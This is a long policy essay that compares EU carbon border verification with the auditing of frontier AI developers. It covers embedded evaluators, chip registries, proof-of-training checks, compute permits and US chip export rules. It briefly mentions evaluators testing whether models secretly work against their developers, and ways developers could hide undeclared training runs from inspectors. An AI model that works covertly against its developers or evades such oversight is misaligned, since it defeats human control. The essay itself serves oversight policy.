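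A verifier must ask the mill to correct every error the verifier finds. If the mill doesn't, the remaining errors count as material once they exceed 5% of the emissions per tonne of product. The invented mill's sheet has emissions of 2.37 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, so the limit is about 0.12 tonnes. On 1,000 tonnes of sheet, an error of that size would be worth just under €10,000 at the full charge and the third-quarter certificate price. The verifier can also treat a smaller error as material if the kind of error is serious enough.

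A colleague who took no part in the verification then has to review the file. After that, the verifier gives "reasonable assurance" that the emissions report is free from material misstatement. The European Commission defines this assurance as high but not absolute.

The mill pays the verifier, an obvious weakness that the EU tries to limit with rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier can't check a mill that it owns or shares finances with, or an emissions report that it helped to write. A lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five years in a row can't verify it again for three years. The accreditation body can suspend a verifier that breaks the rules, so a verifier that breaks them to please one customer could lose all its others.

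### The shortage of verifiers

Foreign producers have learned to calculate their emissions faster than the EU has found people to check them. By the third quarter of 2025, 95% of importers above the 50-tonne threshold were reporting actual emissions, compared with 11% of importers when reporting began in 2023, according to the European Commission's *The application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025). But nobody had to verify those figures, so it isn't known how many would pass an audit.

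*State-of-play CBAM accreditation*, a table from around summer 2026, lists 24 national bodies that had agreed to accredit CBAM verifiers. Fourteen were ready to take applications, but only four (in Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) were already accepting them from companies outside the EU. In *CBAM verification*, DEKRA, another verification company, expected the first accreditations around September 2026. SCS expected its own accreditation by the end of the year.

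Verifiers also have little time. Importers must declare their 2026 emissions by 30 September 2027, and an importers' association quoted in SteelOrbis' *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension* points out that verification of a full year's production can't start until January 2027. That leaves eight or nine months for first audits worldwide, each of which requires a visit. GMK Center, a Ukrainian consultancy, adds that manufacturers are poorly prepared and that accreditation bodies can't predict how many will ask for verification.

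The Luxembourg government's *Verification of emission* advises importers to budget for default values in 2026, and explains that the EU set lower mark-ups for 2026 and 2027 because it expected a shortage of verifiers. Trade can therefore continue while the EU trains more of them. If an AI measure had no equivalent of a default value and there were too few qualified auditors, the government would have to keep careful developers out of the market or let unaudited ones in.

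### Auditors inside AI laboratories

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Similarly, an inspector cannot determine the emissions from making steel by examining only the finished coil.

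Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to let evaluators inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had received "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also bringing in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture.

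OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

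The table compares these arrangements with CBAM's.

| Step | Steel mill under CBAM | Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving the auditor | A national accreditation body | The developer |
| Access | What the verifier needs to reach an opinion | What the developer agrees to |
| Time on site | A visit at least every two years | From six weeks to an ongoing presence |
| Tolerated error | 5% per tonne of product | No agreed figure |
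| Result | Reasonable assurance about a number | Findings, with the assessor's remaining doubts |
| Editing the report | The mill can correct its data | The developer can seek redactions |

A percentage would be a poor measure of tolerable error for AI. If a developer leaves 4% of its computing out of its declaration, the missing part could be the run that removed a model's safeguards. An AI auditor would need to treat any undeclared training run as material, whatever its size.

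### Who pays the auditors

Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. CBAM lets the mill pay its verifier but forbids other dealings that could affect the verifier's independence, and a commercial relationship this large would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

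Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR has traditionally refused payment from the companies it evaluates but has accepted free access to their models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Some critics think that financial rules are not enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's powers at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks,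 but those supervisors work for the state and a bank can't ask them to leave.

### What the auditors see and can publish

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

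OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are fairly restrictive. Transluce has six weeks, and its staff can look at several models, their unedited reasoning and a selection of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and didn't get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month arrangement that places six Apollo people at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

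Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Internal models may be the most dangerous, so a foreign government that relied on the public report could miss the findings it most needed.

METR has more freedom at Anthropic, which can't veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,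 the redactions generally did not affect anything important to the conclusions. The October assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is probably more commercially sensitive.

### Audits that governments have asked for

The embedded assessments began as voluntary arrangements, but governments are starting to ask for outside audits too. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. The companies will presumably pay the auditors, since they are the ones hiring them.

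The accord may not bring deeper access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four existing assessors, which work under the limits on access and publication described above, as fulfilling its commitments. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that dislikes the findings can't cancel a legally required audit, which partly answers Gyges's objection. The audits would be most useful to a foreign government if the auditor could demand records and the developer couldn't edit the auditor's opinion.

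The larger gap is the lack of common standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that none exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This would help readers judge how independent an assessment was, but unlike CBAM's accreditation, it is not a licence that an authority can withdraw.

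### Evidence from the chips

An auditor who reads a developer's records has to trust that they are complete. Some researchers want to reduce the need for that trust by collecting evidence from the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for doing this by how close they are to use, and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

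Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software has also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Neither method covers a developer's own data centre unless the developer cooperates.

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. It needs no new technology, but somebody would have to visit data centres to check that the chips are where the owners say they are. A location check could do part of this remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000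 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. Nvidia has built optional software that estimates location from such delays, as Reuters reported in December 2025.

Signed records of what a chip has computed are further off. Recent Nvidia chips can already sign a statement of which built-in software they are running, but that reveals little about the training run. The chips also count their own operations, but Ansari considers these counts weak evidence against a cheat, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's software. No working prototype exists of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop one, then another four years before enough data centres have the new chips.

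### Proving that a declared training run took place

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whole training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. It works roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change, but doesn't reveal them.
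2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the model at different stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run to see whether they get the same weights.

Sampling makes inspection practical because inspectors need to check only a small share of the chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them for an undeclared run. An inspector who picks 150 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. But this works only if the inspector knows about all 100,000 chips, so the scheme also needs a reliable registry.

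Repeating a calculation on different chips usually gives slightly different results, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, and a dishonest producer might hide changes within it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One relies on a model's tendency to remember recent training data better than older data. If a saved copy of the model does no better on the data it supposedly just saw than on older data, the training record is suspicious. They tested their methods on language models much smaller than today's.

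A zero-knowledge proof would go further by letting a developer prove mathematically that it followed a declared procedure without revealing the data or the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters. The model in the earlier declaration has 20,000 times as many active parameters and would take many steps to train. The method is still at the research stage, and even a perfect proof would show only which computation took place, not whether the resulting model was safe.

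### The trade-secret objection

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Details of training methods could help competitors, and some safety findings could help criminals. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment because the information could speed up other AI developers.

Anthropic also offers the main reply to the objection, which is to show sensitive information to a few trusted evaluators and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. Apollo and METR have added the right to tell readers when redactions limit what they can conclude. This safeguard is useful, but a reader who learns that the best evidence is missing still has to trust the evaluator's conclusions.

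A border measure could send the full report to the regulator in confidence, much as Transluce's full report goes to the board committee. CBAM already works this way. The verifier must protect the mill's information, but its report to the EU includes the quantity of each product and the identity of some of the mill's suppliers. A developer that trusts its own government with such material may not trust a foreign one, and it has good reason to worry if that government has its own AI companies to promote.

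### Auditing a laboratory in a rival country

CBAM doesn't depend on trusting foreign governments. Ukrainian verifiers, for example, can get accreditation through Sweden's accreditation body. Ukraine's agency assists but has no influence on the decisions, according to Semenova's *The technical details of SWEDAC's accreditation of CBAM verifiers have been announced*. The EU gets verifiers who know the language and the plants, while an EU body keeps the power to approve or reject them.

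An American regulator could in principle accredit auditors in China on the same terms, or a Chinese regulator could do so in California. But the local government could put pressure on an auditor who lives there, and might refuse entry to one who doesn't. Few governments would do either over the carbon content of steel, but they might over a frontier model. An auditor with employee-like access could learn methods that would help a rival build its own model, so the host government would have reason to suspect spying.

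Verifiers can also establish more easily that a steelworks has shown them everything than that an AI laboratory has. A blast furnace is hard to hide, and its output has to match the ore and coal that went in. A laboratory could train a second model in a rented data centre on another continent. Satellites can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre, and electricity use gives a rough idea of its size. But Ansari notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling.

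To trust such an audit, a government would need at least four things: an auditor it can discipline, access to staff and original records, a way to get the findings out of the country unedited, and some assurance that no important training run has been left out. It could probably get the first three soon in a friendly country. The fourth depends on chip registries and hardware records that don't yet exist on the necessary scale. Without it, an audit of a rival's laboratory would cover only what the laboratory chose to declare.

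The hardware can be useful without being tamper-proof, and Ansari recommends aiming for equipment that shows when someone has interfered with it, like the seals the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites. This suits a border measure because, if a seal is broken, the government can treat the developer as unverified without having to prove what the developer did. The EU does the same with a mill that won't let the verifier in.

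## Choosing between a charge, graded access and refusal

CBAM never refuses steel because of its emissions. Importers can buy as many certificates from the EU as they need, and a mill that doesn't disclose its emissions records can still send its steel to Europe under a default value plus a mark-up. This is reasonable for carbon because one more tonne of emissions does little damage by itself, and another mill can cut a tonne to make up for it.

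It is less clear that a government should admit an AI developer on those terms. If the developer can't show that it guards its weights or tests its models, a payment doesn't make the weights more secure or the models safer.

### Prices and quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should set a charge and when it should set a limit. The choice matters because regulators don't know what compliance will cost. With perfect knowledge, they could get the same result either way. A regulator that sets a charge knows what firms will pay for each unit of harm but not how much harm they will prevent, while one that sets a limit knows how much harm they will prevent but not what it will cost.

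Suppose each tonne of CO2 does €75 of damage, and a regulator expects a mill to be able to cut 1,000 tonnes for less than €75 each, when it can cut only 600 that cheaply. With a charge of €75 per tonne, the mill cuts 600 tonnes, which is the right amount. Under an order to cut 1,000, it spends more on each of the last 400 tonnes than the €75 of damage it prevents, so the charge is better.

Weitzman's example of the opposite case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government sets a price per flight, too few airlines may respond, which would be a disaster, or too many may respond, and the extra flights would be useless. Ordering airlines to fly may cost more than necessary, but it gets the right number of planes.

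His general result, slightly rearranged, is:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

- Δ is the advantage of a charge over a limit. If it is negative, the limit is better.
- σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of one more unit of precaution.
- C″ is how fast that cost rises as a firm takes more precautions.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes. It is negative, because each extra precaution usually helps less than the one before.

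The charge is better if the cost of each further unit rises faster than the benefit falls, for example by €4 against €1, and the limit is better if the reverse is true. The result leaves out practical matters such as enforcement, which Weitzman says can also decide the choice.

### Steady harm and rare catastrophe

Some AI harms add up the way damage from carbon emissions does. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, 10,000 mistakes probably do about ten times as much damage as 1,000. Preventing each mistake is worth about the same, so Weitzman's rule favours a charge, provided somebody can count the mistakes.

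Rarity alone doesn't reverse this, because a charge would still be better in theory if every extra €1 million of precautions lowered the chance of a disaster by the same amount. The argument for a limit depends on thresholds. One of Weitzman's examples is "the level of defence which just neutralizes an opponent's offence", and the security of model weights is similar. Security that stops only ordinary criminals is worth very little if an intelligence service is trying to steal the weights. A developer that responds to a charge by improving its security might stop just short of the threshold.

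Weitzman's analysis gives other reasons to prefer a limit to a charge for frontier AI. A charge works less well when precautions are most expensive in the cases where they are most valuable, because firms then cut back on them when they are most needed. Mills reports that the newest models are the hardest to contain, which suggests that AI is such a case. Charges also work best when there are many producers with different costs, because those with lower costs take more precautions. The EU's carbon market covers thousands of plants, but only a few companies develop frontier models.

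The last reason is that a charge may be at a great disadvantage, as Weitzman notes, when harm is hard to measure but a pass-fail test is easy to run. His example is open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Safety practices are likewise easier to check than risk.

### A levy on an unverified developer

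Suppose a developer earns €5 billion a year in a market where full compliance with the safety rules would cost it €200 million a year. The government lets developers skip the rules if they pay a percentage of their revenue there. At 3%, the charge is €150 million, so the developer saves €50 million by paying and changing nothing. Complying becomes cheaper once the rate rises above 4%; at 5%, for example, the charge is €250 million.

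Other companies would switch to complying at different rates. A smaller rival with the same compliance costs but only €1 billion in revenue would pay €50 million at 5%, and would keep paying until the rate reached 20%. So a 5% charge could make the large company careful without changing how the small one behaves.

Suppose that skipping the rules also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does €1 trillion of damage, and that the developer's assets are worth €20 billion. The expected damage is €1 billion a year, five times the cost of preventing it. But the developer can lose no more than its €20 billion, so the accident adds only €20 million a year to its expected costs. It still prefers to pay the 3% charge, and the government would have to save the proceeds for more than 6,600 years to cover the damage.

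The 5% charge does make the developer comply, but only while the government's estimate of compliance costs holds. If a delayed release raises those costs to €300 million, the developer goes back to paying. The government could instead set the charge equal to the expected damage, but then the right rate depends on a probability that nobody can measure:

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected damage per year | Share of the developer's revenue |
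| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | €100 million | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | €1 billion | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | €10 billion | 200% |

If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the rules cost twice as much as the damage they are expected to prevent, so letting the developer pay is efficient. If it is 1 in 100, the right charge is twice what the developer earns in the market, which amounts to refusing it entry. A government that can't tell which case it faces should probably worry more about admitting a dangerous developer than about excluding a safe one, because it can reverse only the second mistake.

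A deposit would address the accident more directly. *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions one that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety issues during a set period. But a company with €20 billion can't deposit €1 trillion, and a fine capped at a share of turnover, like the EU's, has a similar weakness.

### Permits that cost careless developers more

Christoph's compute permits, which he proposed in February 2026, combine a limit with a price. The scheme has six steps:

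1. A regulator uses compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes.
2. It caps the total compute that developers can use for those runs in a given period.
3. Developers obtain permits, counted in units of compute. The regulator can auction them.
4. Independent evaluations help to set a risk multiplier, so a developer with weaker safeguards needs more permits for the same run.
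5. Developers trade permits with each other.
6. The regulator audits developers at random and imposes escalating penalties on those that cheat.

Christoph would spend auction revenue partly on auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

In the earlier example, the careful developer needed permits for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the careless one needed permits for 4.8 × 10^25, although their training runs were the same size. A cap of 9.6 × 10^25 would leave room for eight careful runs or two careless ones. If permits cost €5 million per 10^24 FLOP (an invented price), the careful developer would pay €60 million and the careless one €240 million. The careless developer could save €180 million on permits by becoming careful, but if that cost €200 million, as in the levy example, it would buy the permits instead.

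The cap limits the total amount of risk-weighted training, but a rich and careless developer can still buy permits to train. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to permits, shows that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the regulator adjusts the exchange rate between them. Christoph's multiplier is an exchange rate of this kind. One developer's extra protection against biological misuse doesn't make up for another's failure to secure its weights, so letting the first sell permits to the second may leave the public worse off.

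The permits also depend on the size of the training run, not on what happens to the model afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute thresholds alone, partly because compute does not measure how widely people use a model. The multiplier could correct for this, but only if evaluators knew before training how the developer would release the model.

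Christoph accepts that the scheme would be only one part of a wider system that included incident reporting and rules for particular uses. Carbon markets took years to calibrate and suffered from too many allowances and doubtful offsets, and he expects a permit market to have its own problems. Developers might split a large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private research. He thinks careful design can deal with these problems.

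A government could require permits at its border for the training run behind each foreign model sold in its market. But its cap on those permits would not limit the runs behind models that developers sell elsewhere or keep to themselves.

### What the United States charges for

The US government already takes a share of some AI chip sales to China. In August 2025, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to Fortune (2025). He had wanted 20%. The deal followed an April halt to sales of advanced chips on national security grounds. Later in August, Fortune (2025) reported that the government had not put the 15% share into any published regulation, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies.

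In December 2025, Trump announced a similar arrangement for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, at 25%. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that a US export rule requires the chips, which are made in Taiwan, to go to the United States for testing before they go to China. The importer pays a 25% tariff when the chips arrive in the United States.

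*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the proclamation that created the tariff, exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund of import duty that companies can often claim when they re-export goods. The Congressional Research Service couldn't tell whether the tariff would end up applying to any chips except those bound for other countries.

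The proclamation and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) both justify the tariff as a way to increase domestic chip production and reduce dependence on imports. The rate does not depend on how the buyer will use the chips. A Chinese laboratory that tests its models thoroughly pays the same 25% as one that doesn't test them at all, so the tariff gives neither laboratory a reason to be careful.

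The tariff hasn't been a dependable source of money either. By late February 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. A 25% tariff on that amount would be $600 million, if customs valued the chips at their sale price. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Sales seem to have depended more on permission from one government or the other than on the price.

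The Congressional Research Service also doubts that the charge is legal. The president can use tariffs to adjust imports that threaten national security, but this charge looks more like a fee for exporting. US export control law forbids fees in connection with licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The companies that pay the charge have little reason to sue, since the government could refuse them licences if it lost.

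A US safety charge would face the same constitutional problem if the government collected it on exports. Courts allow a user fee that matches the cost of a government service, so a fee that covered the cost of inspecting buyers would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a percentage of the chips' value.

Revenue can also distort the decision to grant a licence, because a government that earns a quarter of each sale has a reason to approve more sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former US officials are concerned that the government is trading national security decisions for revenue.

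### Treating unverified developers as high-risk

The US export rule also contains something close to a default value. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must certify that it meets a list of conditions to sell H200s to China. Officials judge the licence application on its merits if the exporter provides this certification or promises to do so before export; otherwise, they start from a presumption of refusal.

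The conditions mostly protect American supply. For example, a company can ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must check the performance of a sample of the chips. None of the conditions concerns how the buyer trains or tests AI models, but a government could use the same structure to ask about training and testing.

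For AI developers, the default would be a set of assumptions instead of a number. The government would assume that an unverified developer had weak security, had not tested for dangerous capabilities and had a model as capable as its computing power could plausibly produce. It would restrict the developer accordingly until the developer supplied evidence to the contrary.

The restrictions on a developer that avoided an audit would have to be at least as strict as those on one that had failed it. Otherwise a developer that expected to fail would avoid the audit. The dirtiest mills have a similar incentive under CBAM, because they do better on its 2026 default values than they would with verified data.

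A strict default also hurts careful developers that can't find or afford an auditor, especially small ones. The government could offer temporary, limited access to developers that have applied for an audit and are waiting for it. It should also say in advance what a developer will get for passing, because companies will spend more on evidence if they know the reward. A steel mill with verified emissions can calculate its customer's bill, while an American chip exporter that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review.

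### More access for verified developers

Graded access gives developers or chip buyers more access as they provide more evidence of safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a simple domestic version with two grades. Only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, while training runs below 10^26 FLOP would face a lighter burden.

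In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) suggests a more gradual system for models that companies use internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators would track the compute at risk, the hours testers had spent attacking the model, and a score for how robust its alignment was. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. A risky developer would have to do more safety work, whereas Christoph's scheme lets it buy more permits. This makes Mehta's system better suited to catastrophic risks. The alignment score is its weak point, because tests of model behaviour are unreliable. Testers' hours are easy to count, but a developer could pad them.

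Partial access reduces some risks much more than others. If an unverified developer can serve only 10,000 business customers instead of 10 million people, criminals have fewer chances to misuse its model. But the number of customers doesn't affect how easily a thief can steal the weights. Limiting the developer's chips would restrict what it can train next, though by less each year as training becomes more efficient. For theft and loss of control, a government should therefore set a minimum standard and refuse developers that don't meet it.

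A simple scheme for model access could have three grades:

| What the developer has shown | What it can sell | What it pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or it failed an audit | Models well behind the frontier | A registration fee |
| It meets minimum security rules and is waiting for a full audit | Its current models, to existing customers, for up to a year | The cost of the audit |
| It passed a full audit | Frontier models, until the audit expires | The cost of the next audit |

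The fees in this scheme pay for inspection and don't buy an exemption from it. The government could also charge for steady, countable harms, but it would have to choose those harms carefully. For instance, a charge for each incident that developers report would encourage them to report fewer.

The middle grade also makes the scheme easier to enforce. If a developer fails an audit after hospitals and banks have come to depend on its model, a government whose only penalty is a complete ban may not dare to impose one. Stopping the developer from taking new customers would harm the public much less, so the developer is more likely to believe the threat.

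## Attaching safety conditions to chip exports

US export rules already vary access to AI chips by the buyer's country. They also require audits of some data centres, and companies that break the terms can lose access. The government wrote these rules to keep computing power away from rival armed forces and intelligence services, and they have required little of buyers on AI safety.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

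The Biden administration issued the most elaborate of these rules in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on where the buyer was based. The table converts the rule's performance limits into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips.

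| Where the buyer was based | Chips it could get |
| --- | --- |
| The United States or one of 18 partner countries | No general limit, once it had certified how it would use them |
| Most other countries, as an approved data-centre operator | About 40,000 per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Most other countries, as an ordinary buyer | About 1,700 a year without a full licence, then licences up to a national total of about 50,000 by the end of 2027 |
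| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of refusal |

The US government could double a country's chip limit if the country gave assurances that it would protect the chips. The Bureau set the limits for approved operators about a year behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need. Large cloud companies from partner countries could build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

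An approved operator had to accept detailed conditions:

- An accredited outside assessor certified every year that its data centres met a strict US government standard for cloud security.
- It kept the weights of the largest closed models on dedicated machines. If someone could copy the weights out through a connection within six months, that connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API.
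- It could not train a model with more than 10^26 operations outside the United States and partner countries, or for a customer based outside them, without permission.
- Twice a year it reported how many advanced chips it had at each site.
- It opened its records and buildings to American inspectors, and could lose its approval if it didn't comply.

The rule set thorough security requirements, which are one kind of safety practice, but it did not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or report accidents during training. Developers in Brazil would have faced a cap on chip purchases and those in partner countries would not, regardless of how careful they were. The Bureau did expect some safety benefit from delaying the spread of model weights and the largest clusters abroad, because developers would have time to understand each generation of models first.

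The rule also made operators responsible for making sure the chips were not used for censorship or unlawful surveillance. So American officials were already willing to hold a data centre accountable for how its customers used computing power.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescission also removed the export control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

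### What Chinese buyers must promise

Case-by-case licences to export Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China have been available since January 2026. Their terms protect American supply and also restrict how the chips are used after the sale. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence without approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The exporter must list the intended remote customers from China and seven other countries. Military and intelligence users may not get remote access even to an algorithm that somebody else trained on the chips.

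The US government therefore already claims some authority over models that foreign companies train on exported chips, and uses it to control who receives them. A requirement to test such a model before anyone receives it would have the same basis, that the model was trained on exported chips.

Such a requirement would be harder to enforce than to write, because the Bureau relies largely on the buyer's promises after the chips are exported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the H200 policy creates enforcement problems and gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

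### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving BIS this authority but argues that the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud services too narrowly.

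Before Congress finished, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and controls the shipment of chips instead of their rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power (more than about 760 H100s) to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres sharing work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several sites.

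The rule also applies when a chip's use changes. An operator that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it rents a large block of them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already renting to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The Bureau reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts.

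A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Unlike a border adjustment, this puts no matching requirement on domestic companies. If an American and a Malaysian cloud company both built in Malaysia, only the Malaysian company's chips would need a licence.

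The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, require more licences, lower their status in the export control system or blacklist the companies involved. Import restrictions would use US buying power to protect the country's leverage as a supplier.

The Bureau's summary of the rule lists no condition on how a customer trains or tests its models. The control on changes of use is the most useful part for a safety measure, because it keeps the operator answerable after the chips arrive. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

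### Proposals that would add safety

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, proposes an agreement between the United States and the allies that control the supply of advanced chips. The title comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI with other countries, especially those that would otherwise gain least. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. In effect, a country would get secure access to chips by regulating its developers, and would risk exclusion if it didn't.

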